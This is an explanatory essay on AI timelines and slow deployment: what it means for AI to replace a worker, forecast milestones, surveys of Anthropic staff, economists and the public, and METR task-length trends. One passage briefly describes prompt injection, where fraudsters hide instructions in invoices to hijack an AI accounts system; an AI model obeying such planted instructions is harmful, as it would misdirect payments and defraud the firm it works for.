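# Short AI timelines and slow deployment: when could AI replace human workers?

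## What does it mean to say that AI can replace a worker?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "timelines" for forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level of ability, such as matching human experts. Much of the public interest in these forecasts is about whether employers will replace workers with AI. Many people at AI companies expect AI that can do what a trained employee does within a few years, while many economists expect jobs to change far more slowly. Part of this disagreement is factual, but part comes from the phrase "AI can replace a worker", which covers several different claims.

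An exchange among readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the confusion. One reader forecast AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs", which is a claim about ability. Others replied by offering bets on unemployment among college graduates, and one restated the forecast as a claim that AI would replace 90% of knowledge-work positions. Someone could be right about the ability and still lose both bets.

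### Four claims about one accounts clerk

Consider a clerk who handles supplier invoices at a mid-sized company. For each invoice she checks the amount against the purchase order and the record of delivery, assigns it to an account in the ledger, gets a manager's approval and schedules the payment. When the numbers disagree she finds out why, which may mean a call to the warehouse or an awkward email to the supplier. At the end of the month she reconciles the ledger with the bank statement. Someone who says that AI can replace her might mean any of these:

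1. AI can do a task in her job, such as matching invoices to purchase orders (the task claim).
2. AI can do every task in her job (the job claim).
3. Her employer could run her job without a person and come out ahead (the profit claim).
4. Most jobs like hers have in fact gone (the displacement claim).

The task claim is the easiest to check, because a company can run the software on old invoices and count its errors. Suppose the software matches 95% of invoices correctly and the company receives a thousand a month, so fifty are matched wrongly. Unless the software can flag the doubtful ones, someone, probably the clerk, has to check all thousand to find the errors.

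The job claim depends on all the work around the matching. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner describes a colleague at her policy research centre at Georgetown University who spends nearly all her time on the centre's finances. The colleague uses several clumsy university portals and follows guidance spread across different documents, some of them out of date. She also has to know whom to ask for an exception and stay on good terms with those people. This work is hard to automate because so little of it exists as text that could be pasted into a model, even though, as Toner says, it doesn't take exceptional intellect. A system built for Georgetown would probably not work elsewhere without being rebuilt. So the job claim may come true years after the task claim, and at different times for different employers.

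The profit claim holds only if the clerk's salary exceeds the cost of running the AI, connecting it to the ledger and the bank, checking its work and covering the losses from its mistakes. Accounts offices also deal with people who try to cause mistakes. Fraudsters have long sent forged invoices, and they can now hijack an AI system by hiding instructions in a document it reads, an attack called prompt injection. Toner lists exposure to hostile outsiders as one reason AI will remain much easier to use in some industries than in others.

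The displacement claim is about what thousands of employers have done. One waits until its accounting software is due for renewal, another keeps its clerk until she retires, and a third has never looked into using AI. Each of these delays can last for years after switching to AI would first save money.

The four claims need not come true in a fixed order. The company could make its suppliers use a web form that rejects any invoice without a matching order. That would remove most of the awkward emails, which AI could not handle, and the clerk may lose her job even though no AI can do everything she did. Conversely, AI might manage all her tasks while the law still requires a person to sign for the payments. The job claim is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the displacement claim.

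Capability is what an AI system can do when someone sets it up well and tests it. Both the task claim and the job claim are about capability. Deployment is the use of a system for real work, and it starts when the software first pays a real supplier. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and society, along with the organisational changes this requires, of which the web form is a small example. The deployment lag is the time between AI being able to do a job and AI doing most of that job in the economy. Some clerks may still have jobs at the end of the lag, since firms could keep them on to supervise.

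Replacement also has degrees. The blog Planned Obsolescence proposes imagining what would happen to a sector's output if every human were removed. Farm output would fall to zero, however good the tractors are, because no tractor can farm by itself. The blog distinguishes three thresholds. At adequacy, AI can produce something without people, however badly. At parity, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing all the humans. At supremacy, removing the humans would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

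At adequacy, an accounts office with no human staff would pay some of its suppliers, but late and with errors. No employer would choose that. At parity, people would probably still be better at many parts of the work, and worth employing for those. But an employer doesn't need to wait for supremacy, because removing a person also saves a salary, and the saving may exceed the value of the lost output.

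### AI agents and the drop-in remote worker

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. A chatbot can explain how to reconcile a ledger, but an agent can open the ledger and try to do it. Toner gives the example of Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop for employees. Claude decided what to stock, set the prices and negotiated with customers. It also failed to take $100 for drinks that cost $15, gave customers a payment address that did not exist, and sold metal cubes at a loss. Newer agents are better, but the trial shows that an agent, unlike a chatbot, takes actions itself, so its errors cost money directly.

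The most ambitious version of the agent is the drop-in remote worker, an AI system that a firm could hire like a remote employee without redesigning the work around it. The phrase became prominent through *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), a book-length series of essays by a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). Axios (2024) called the series a useful synthesis of high-level conversations in Silicon Valley but said it relied on a lot of speculation.

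Aschenbrenner listed what the chatbots of the time would need before they could become such workers. They lacked background. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, resembled a smart new hire five minutes after arriving, who has read none of the company's documents and met none of the team. They could think about a problem for the equivalent of a few minutes, whereas most valuable projects take people days or months. They also could not use a computer as a person does to make calls, send emails, and work with shared documents and office software. An agent without these limits could join a firm, read its documents, message its colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. Aschenbrenner expected firms to integrate such an agent far more easily than the weaker models before it.

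The idea matters so much in arguments about timelines because, if such a system existed at a low price, the job claim and the profit claim would become true at almost the same time for a very large number of jobs. Toner objects that it assumes AI will lose what she and others call jaggedness, the tendency to be excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem to people about equally hard. She also doubts that "remote" work can be cleanly separated from in-person work. An event planner can do most of the job online but will do it worse without ever walking through a venue. A senior chemist can advise on an experiment by video call, but the advice is good because of decades spent building and repairing apparatus by hand.

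### The milestones forecasters use

Forecasters usually pick a milestone and estimate its date rather than asking directly when AI will replace workers. The choice of milestone matters a great deal. Planned Obsolescence estimates that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years.

The narrowest milestones come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. One is the automated coder, an AI that could replace all the coders at a company developing advanced AI. To qualify, the AI must use 5% of the company's computing power to keep the project moving as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI.

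A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) must pass this test and also have what the project calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. It has to use 1% of the company's computing power to match a staff in which every human researcher is as good as the best one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say more plainly that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is roughly parity on the Planned Obsolescence scale, measured against an exceptionally strong human team. People could still add something by working alongside the AI, although the AI Futures Project also describes a SAR as making all human researchers obsolete.

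Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) extends the idea from one industry to all desk work. The AI Futures Project defines it as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The system must be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once using half of the country's AI-relevant computing power, but it doesn't have to do them all at once. Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI more briefly as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The two definitions are close but not identical, since the first covers only 95% of remote jobs and many white-collar jobs are not remote.

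Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces the term from a 1997 text on international security to OpenAI's 2018 charter. The 1997 text used it in relation to industrial and military operations, while the charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* bases its definition on human cognition instead.

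The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and skilled forecasters, has the most useful definition of AGI for forecasts about jobs. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that these professionals perform. Running the system must also cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

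Under the second condition, a system that cost four times as much as the accounts clerk would count as AGI, even though her employer would lose money by switching unless it was also much faster or more accurate. The employer might also still need a person for the remaining 10% of tasks. The panel's forecasts are for the date when more than half its members will agree that such a system exists, which could be somewhat later than when the system arrives.

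The broadest milestones include manual work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) defined "human-level machine intelligence" as the point when machines collectively perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. It took the tasks from O\*NET, a database of what American occupations involve. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) uses an older milestone with the same initials, "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey defines full automation of labour as the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both milestones, it asked respondents to ignore roles where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

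| Milestone | Physical work? | Cost condition | Actual adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | No | 5% of the developer's computing power; no comparison with wages | No |
| SAR | No | 1% of the developer's computing power for research taste, 5% for coding; no comparison with wages | No |
| TED-AI | No | Any tenth of US remote jobs on half of US AI-relevant computing power; no comparison with wages | No |
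| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | No | At most five times the cost of human labour | No, but the system must be on sale |
| Human-level machine intelligence | Yes | None | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | No |
| Full automation of labour | Yes | Cheaper than human workers | No |

None of these milestones requires anyone to have lost a job. Grace and colleagues told their respondents, who were published AI researchers, to "think feasibility, not adoption". It is not clear that the instruction worked. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour should arrive close together. Yet the combined forecasts placed full automation more than sixty years later, and the gap had also appeared in both earlier rounds of the survey, including the one behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*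 (2017).

Grace and colleagues do not know why. The questions differed in small ways. Only people asked about occupations had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering, and only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues also raise the possibility that respondents may have considered adoption when answering about occupations, despite the instruction. If so, professional AI researchers mistook a claim about feasibility for the displacement claim, much as the blog readers did.

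### Two views that one person can hold

People with short timelines expect AI to match human experts within a few years. They point to rapid and fairly steady gains in capability, and many expect AI to speed up its own development.

According to the slow-deployment view, AI will take many years to replace workers widely, even if its capabilities grow fast. Proponents argue that firms must first come to trust AI systems and reorganise work around them, and that better models remove only some of the obstacles.

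These are answers to different questions. Someone can consistently believe that AI will soon be able to do everything the accounts clerk does and that most accounts clerks will keep their jobs for long afterwards. Even the best-known opponents in this debate agree on some points. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very fast AI progress, and *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay predicting gradual change. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two sides wrote together and published in Asterisk in 2025, expects diffusion to stay fairly gradual until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as top humans, only faster and cheaper. It also says that if such AI were developed and deployed within a decade, the world would not be normal.

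They disagree about whether the obstacles would survive AI of that kind. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones until the usual list of AI's limitations no longer matters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay on gradual change, reply in the Asterisk piece that strong AGI is a joint property of a system and its environment. They do not think a laboratory can produce it alone, because building it will require feedback from real-world use, which limits the pace. If they are right, slow deployment would delay the capability itself as well as its effects on jobs.

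## Who expects AI workers soon, who does not, and what do they disagree about?

The earliest forecasts put AI that could replace a company's researchers in 2027, while the median expert on a large panel expects AGI in 2050. Forecasters define their milestones differently and attach different conditions, so the table below gives the definition and conditions for each date. Two of its rows come from papers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) extrapolates recent trends in how much AI research AI can do by itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts from surveys, markets and models.

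| Source | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | September 2026 | AI does AI research projects that take people months | By mid-2028 ("tentative") | Recent trends continue |
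| Markets and computing-power models, in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | Early 2026 | AGI, variously defined | Central estimates in the 2030s | Varies |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | It happens before 2100 |
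| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 | None stated |

The newest forecast, by Lifland and colleagues, has changed a lot in a few months. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected a SAR soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November the whole group thought 2027 likely, mainly because of a METR estimate of how much AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. They published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. The forecast is also conditional, and it would no longer apply if AI companies adopted the industry-wide pause that the group is calling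 for.

The 2050 date is conditional too. It applies only if most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert on the panel gave that an 80% chance. Someone who accepted both the date and the 80% estimate would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065, so her unconditional median would fall between those years. She would also give AGI a 20% chance by 2039, so she would not confidently reject short timelines.

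Some of the panel's questions are also about what its members will say, and this has caused confusion. *Introducing LEAP*, the Effective Altruism Forum post that announced the panel, drew criticism over a figure of 23% for "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute had reported the figure as the probability of rapid progress, and later corrected the wording. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario as the best match for the state of AI. That share can differ greatly from the probability. For example, a forecaster who was certain that progress would be moderate, and that a quarter of the panel would exaggerate it, would answer 25% while giving rapid progress no chance.

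### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The last two rows of the table come from one survey of AI researchers, and each side of the debate could cite one of them as support. In 2023 the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. A year earlier the dates were 2060 and 2164, so the gap between them shrank from 104 years to 69.

The two wordings produced very different estimates of how long full automation might take, but the gap is much smaller for how soon it might become possible. Respondents gave a 10% chance that all tasks could be automated by 2027, and a 10% chance that all occupations could be by 2037.

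AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, asked only some participants the question about all tasks. The gap is therefore between combined answers, and individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves. The gap still shows that a small change in wording can move an expert forecast by more than a working lifetime.

The survey asked only about feasibility, not deployment, so the 2116 date is weak support for the slow-deployment view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mistakenly describes the later milestone as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

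The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one of its kind when that review appeared in early 2026. Its respondents had not seen the AI agents of 2025 and 2026, so the survey is better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what AI researchers believe now.

### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In October 2026 Anthropic's research arm published *The AI Expectations Gap*, which compares the company's staff with the American public. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults between 11 and 23 August and weighted the answers to represent the country, and that Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff between 9 and 12 August.

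On average, Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expect it to be able to do 28% of theirs. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their work, compared with 5% of US workers. But 95% of the staff also expect Anthropic to employ more people a year from now, so they don't seem to think that AI's growing share of their work will shrink the company in the near term.

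Anthropic's staff are much gloomier about the country as a whole. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese account of the findings, most of them expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most US workers expect no more than about 8%. The current rate is 4.2%. Anthropic's researchers also calculated the economic growth that each person's answers implied for 2030. The median was 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for the staff, compared with growth of 2.2% last year.

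Mediafax's *Scenarii-șoc prezentate de Anthropic*, a Romanian report, describes a separate economic model that Anthropic built. In the model's middle scenario, AI can do about half of knowledge work, and growth is also 5.4%. In its most extreme scenario, growth is 15.4% and unemployment is 11.9%. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to these scenarios, but the typical employee's answers imply faster growth than even the most extreme one. The public in this survey is more sceptical than Anthropic's employees, but the typical American's answers still imply more than twice last year's growth.

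Anthropic staff and the American public barely differ over what AI can do today. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thinks a current system can design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. But nine in ten staff expect AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of Americans think AI will never manage it, compared with at most 2% of Anthropic staff.

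Anthropic's employees and the public therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will improve. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also tend to expect higher unemployment, and NDTV quotes Anthropic's finding that the link is "very similar". This correlation doesn't show how anyone reasons, but it is consistent with both groups having roughly the same idea of what capable AI would do to employment, and the employees expecting much more capable AI.

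### What economists expect if the capability arrives

Economists may differ from AI companies in the same way. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that published estimates of growth vary so widely largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI while most economists do not.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The researchers came from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 in industry and 25 in policy), 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. They paid participants to complete the survey, which took eight hours on average.

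Each respondent first forecast the US economy with no assumption about AI, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, paralegal, clerical worker and customer service agent, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. For the accounts clerk, the rapid scenario comes close to assuming that AI can do her whole job and would cost no more than she does. It leaves open whether anyone would replace her, and the instructions reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of integration could delay real use.

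The main measure of jobs was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| Group | 2030, no assumption | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, no assumption | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
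| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

(For economists in 2030 under rapid progress, the paper's text gives 59.3% and its chart 59.1%.)

The groups' forecasts are close. Even the AI specialists, when told to assume that machines will outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, expect labour force participation to fall by less than three percentage points by then. For 2050, the median economist expects participation of 55.0% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute this 4.2-point difference to AI and estimate that it amounts to around 10 million lost jobs. They attribute the rest of the fall to an ageing population and other trends largely unrelated to AI.

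A fall of that size would be serious but far from the end of human work. However, participation doesn't capture all displacement, because a clerk who loses her job and keeps applying for others still counts as part of the labour force. The survey also covered unemployment separately. The median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was 6% among economists and 8% among AI specialists.

The medians also leave out a great deal of uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that economists are 80% confident that labor force participation in 2050 would be between 45.5% and 61% after rapid AI progress. The top of that range is roughly the level economists expect for 2030 anyway, while the bottom would mean that tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

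To find out where the doubt comes from, Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and split their variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For participation in 2050:

- 56.7% came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario;
- 39.7% came from economists disagreeing with one another about what would happen within the same scenario;
- 3.5% came from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would occur;
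- 0.2% came from economists disagreeing about which scenario would occur.

Almost all the disagreement among economists was about the effects of AI at a given level of ability. Karger and colleagues present this as evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics".

The result is real, but the last figure would have been small almost regardless of what the economists thought about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If two economists at 6.7% and 20% agreed that rapid rather than slow progress would lower participation by 4.2 points, their overall forecasts would differ by only about half a point. If they agreed instead that rapid progress would cut participation to 20%, their forecasts would differ by about five points. Disagreement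 about capability has little effect on the forecasts in this sample because few of the economists expect even very capable AI to push most people out of the labour force.

Results from a separate panel, surveyed in February 2026, also support Karger and colleagues. That panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than their respondents had, but its economic forecasts were little different. The economists in the main study also thought at least moderate AI progress was more likely than not. On average, they gave a 47.4% chance to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost any freelance software job that takes a person five days, and 14.0% to the rapid one. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a combined probability for the two scenarios of 61% among economists and 62% among AI specialists.

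The study is an imperfect guide to what economists think. Only two of the 69 respondents were the kind of well-known figures the researchers had hoped to recruit, such as Nobel laureates, and the sample was younger and more European than the invitation list. The researchers reweighted the answers for experience and location. The scenarios also combine office work with robotics, so two people who both assumed "rapid" progress may have imagined different AI capabilities. In written comments, respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robots.

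Some of the gap between the communities' growth forecasts probably also comes from how the surveys asked about growth. The public in this study, asked directly and shown a chart of past growth, expected an average of 2.4% a year for the five years to 2030. Anthropic derived 5.4% for 2030 from the answers of another sample of American adults. The surveys took place several months apart and cover slightly different periods, but these differences seem unlikely to explain a figure more than twice as high. The AI specialists expected 3.7% even under rapid progress, while the answers of Anthropic's staff implied 17.1% with no such assumption.

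### Why do the groups expect different things?

People at AI companies often use models before release, but this may not explain why their expectations differ from the public's. TecnoAndroid argues that if it did, staff should rate today's AI more highly than the public does, yet on complex tasks the two groups' ratings nearly match. The argument isn't conclusive. Some staff may have had only released products in mind when they answered. Staff could also learn from successive internal models how fast AI is improving without changing their opinion of the current one.

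Much of what insiders see is public. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), by November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent labour for every workday of human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The AI Futures Project changed its forecast because of a report by outside evaluators. Secret knowledge may partly explain insiders' short timelines, but outsiders who closely follow the published figures can reach timelines just as short.

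There is better evidence that regularly working with AI affects what people expect of it. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expect it to manage at least seven of the survey's eight tasks by 2030, compared with 28% of those who have never used AI. The tasks ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. IT之家 reports that, among occupational groups, skilled tradespeople and workers in production and transport expect AI to take on the smallest share of their work, which lowers the national average.

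On average, Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, compared with 28% for all US workers. The fairest comparison is with other technical workers. Americans in computing, engineering and science expect 33%, and those among them who use AI regularly expect 40%. Comparing Anthropic's staff with these regular users narrows the gap from 47 points to 35, or by about a quarter. The remaining gap may still partly reflect how Anthropic's staff use AI, since they use it more intensively and with larger budgets. For tasks that suit AI, such as summarising a document, 59% of Anthropic's staff say it cuts the time to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work.

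A survey of about 9,700 Claude users, described in The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*, similarly found that people who delegate more of their work to Claude expect AI to take on more of it over the coming year. We can't tell from any of these surveys whether delegating work convinces people that AI will improve quickly or whether people who already believe this delegate more. The Claude survey also found that workers in occupations with high and low exposure to AI expected similar gains over the year, so optimism about the trend is not limited to those whose jobs AI suits best.

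Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, offers a more optimistic version of the daily-work explanation. He says Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI. If that lead fully explained the difference in answers, American technical workers would answer in early 2028 roughly as Anthropic's staff did in August 2026. In one small sign that opinion is moving, the share of US adults who expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose from 39% in August to 44% in a September survey of 7,613 people, according to NDTV. That is still far below the 91% at Anthropic.

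The choice of historical comparison probably does more to explain why the economists expect very capable AI to change growth so little. When Karger and colleagues asked them why, the most common answer was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Economists cited electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to raise productivity measurably. People with short timelines tend to extrapolate from the recent history of AI itself. Lifland and colleagues, for example, project the rate of AI progress forward and arrive at 2027.

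These written reasons show how economists justify their forecasts. They are weaker evidence of what caused the forecasts, since people can choose a number on instinct and then find an analogy to support it. The survey may also have encouraged economists to reason from history. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the charts of past data it displayed may have drawn forecasts towards the old trend.

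Self-selection and social circle are plausible explanations, but these surveys cannot test them. People who expect AI to transform the world have an obvious reason to apply to Anthropic, and once there they work alongside others who agree. This fits both the near-unanimity of the staff and the wider spread of views among the broader group of AI specialists in the economists' study, the middle half of whom gave the slow scenario a probability between 16.5% and 60%. But Anthropic's staff could also agree because they have all seen the same strong evidence. Surveying new employees before their first day and again a year later would help to separate self-selection from the influence of colleagues.

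Nobody has tested whether financial interest affects the forecasts, either. Anthropic sells AI, and its value depends heavily on what investors think AI will be able to do. Employees may also find it easier to believe in a future that makes their work important. But a forecast of unemployment above 12% does not obviously help promote a product. An interest in selling AI also does not easily explain the shortest timelines in the table, which come from people who want AI companies to stop. A first test could compare the forecasts of employees who own shares with those of employees who don't, although the two groups would also differ in other ways.

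### Disagreement within each camp

Anthropic's leaders disagree in public, or at least differ in emphasis. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. IBTimes UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'* describes an analysis McCrory published in July 2026, in which he found no sign of mass unemployment caused by AI. Occupations in which people use Claude most heavily to automate tasks had done no worse than others. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

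Both men could be right, since McCrory was describing the present and the next twelve months, and Amodei's period extends beyond that. But they would give a government quite different impressions of how urgently it should prepare. McCrory is also more cautious than most of his colleagues, who expect unemployment to almost triple by 2030. He expects AI to have added little to unemployment by the middle of 2027.

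Superforecasters are hard to place in either camp. In the economists' study, they gave slow progress a 45.0% chance, more than the economists did. But on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, they expect AGI to arrive three years earlier than the experts do. They also give even odds that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

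Economists disagree most about the rapid scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled economists' forecasts for that scenario, the result was about a 14% chance that the labor force participation rate would be below 45% in 2050. With today's adult population, a rate that low would mean more than 45 million fewer people working or looking for work.

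## What is the case that human-level AI is only a few years away?

The argument for short timelines has four steps. First, AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and the growth has been regular enough to extrapolate. Second, AI companies are handing a growing share of their own research to AI. Third, this produces better models sooner, and they take over still more of the research. Fourth, systems that can match the best AI researchers soon learn to do other desk work.

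There is less evidence for the later steps of the argument. There are seven years of data on task length, but only about one year on faster research, mostly from a single company. There is almost no evidence yet on how skill at AI research would carry over to a job like the accounts clerk's.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Ordinary test scores don't show a long-term trend, because AI systems soon get nearly everything right and researchers then write a harder test with a different scale. METR instead measures tasks by how long they take people, assuming that a task which takes an hour is harder than one which takes a minute. According to Second Thoughts' May 2025 blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, METR combined three sets of tasks. One contains 66 fragments of software work that take between one and thirty seconds, and another contains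 research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours.

METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success at any task length. If a task takes a person time *t*, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. For example, with a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. These are hours of human work. The model itself may finish, or fail, in minutes.

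| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Tested in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

(The first three figures come from an older version of METR's task set.)

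METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones, and the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of that release, reports growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have since reported doubling times of about four months.

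The same analysis predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries a task many times and learns from its successes. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

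The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task, ignoring those who failed, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Each of these changes moved the doubling time by less than 10%. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time more, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. It would make long tasks look shorter than they are, so horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows.

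METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model often fails, but few of its tasks are long enough. Above 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed relationship between task length and failure rate. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

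### From 16 hours to a month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, AI would reach tasks of that length 13.5 months after METR's test of Mythos Preview, in about May 2027. At seven months per doubling, it would take almost 24 months, until about March 2028. If the 16-hour starting point were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

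Despite these uncertainties, the dates are fairly close together. It is much less clear what reaching 167 hours would mean. An agent with that horizon would still fail half of the month-long tasks in METR's set. Those tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The clerk, by contrast, does hundreds of small tasks a month, many of which depend on people she knows, and her employer needs the books to balance every month.

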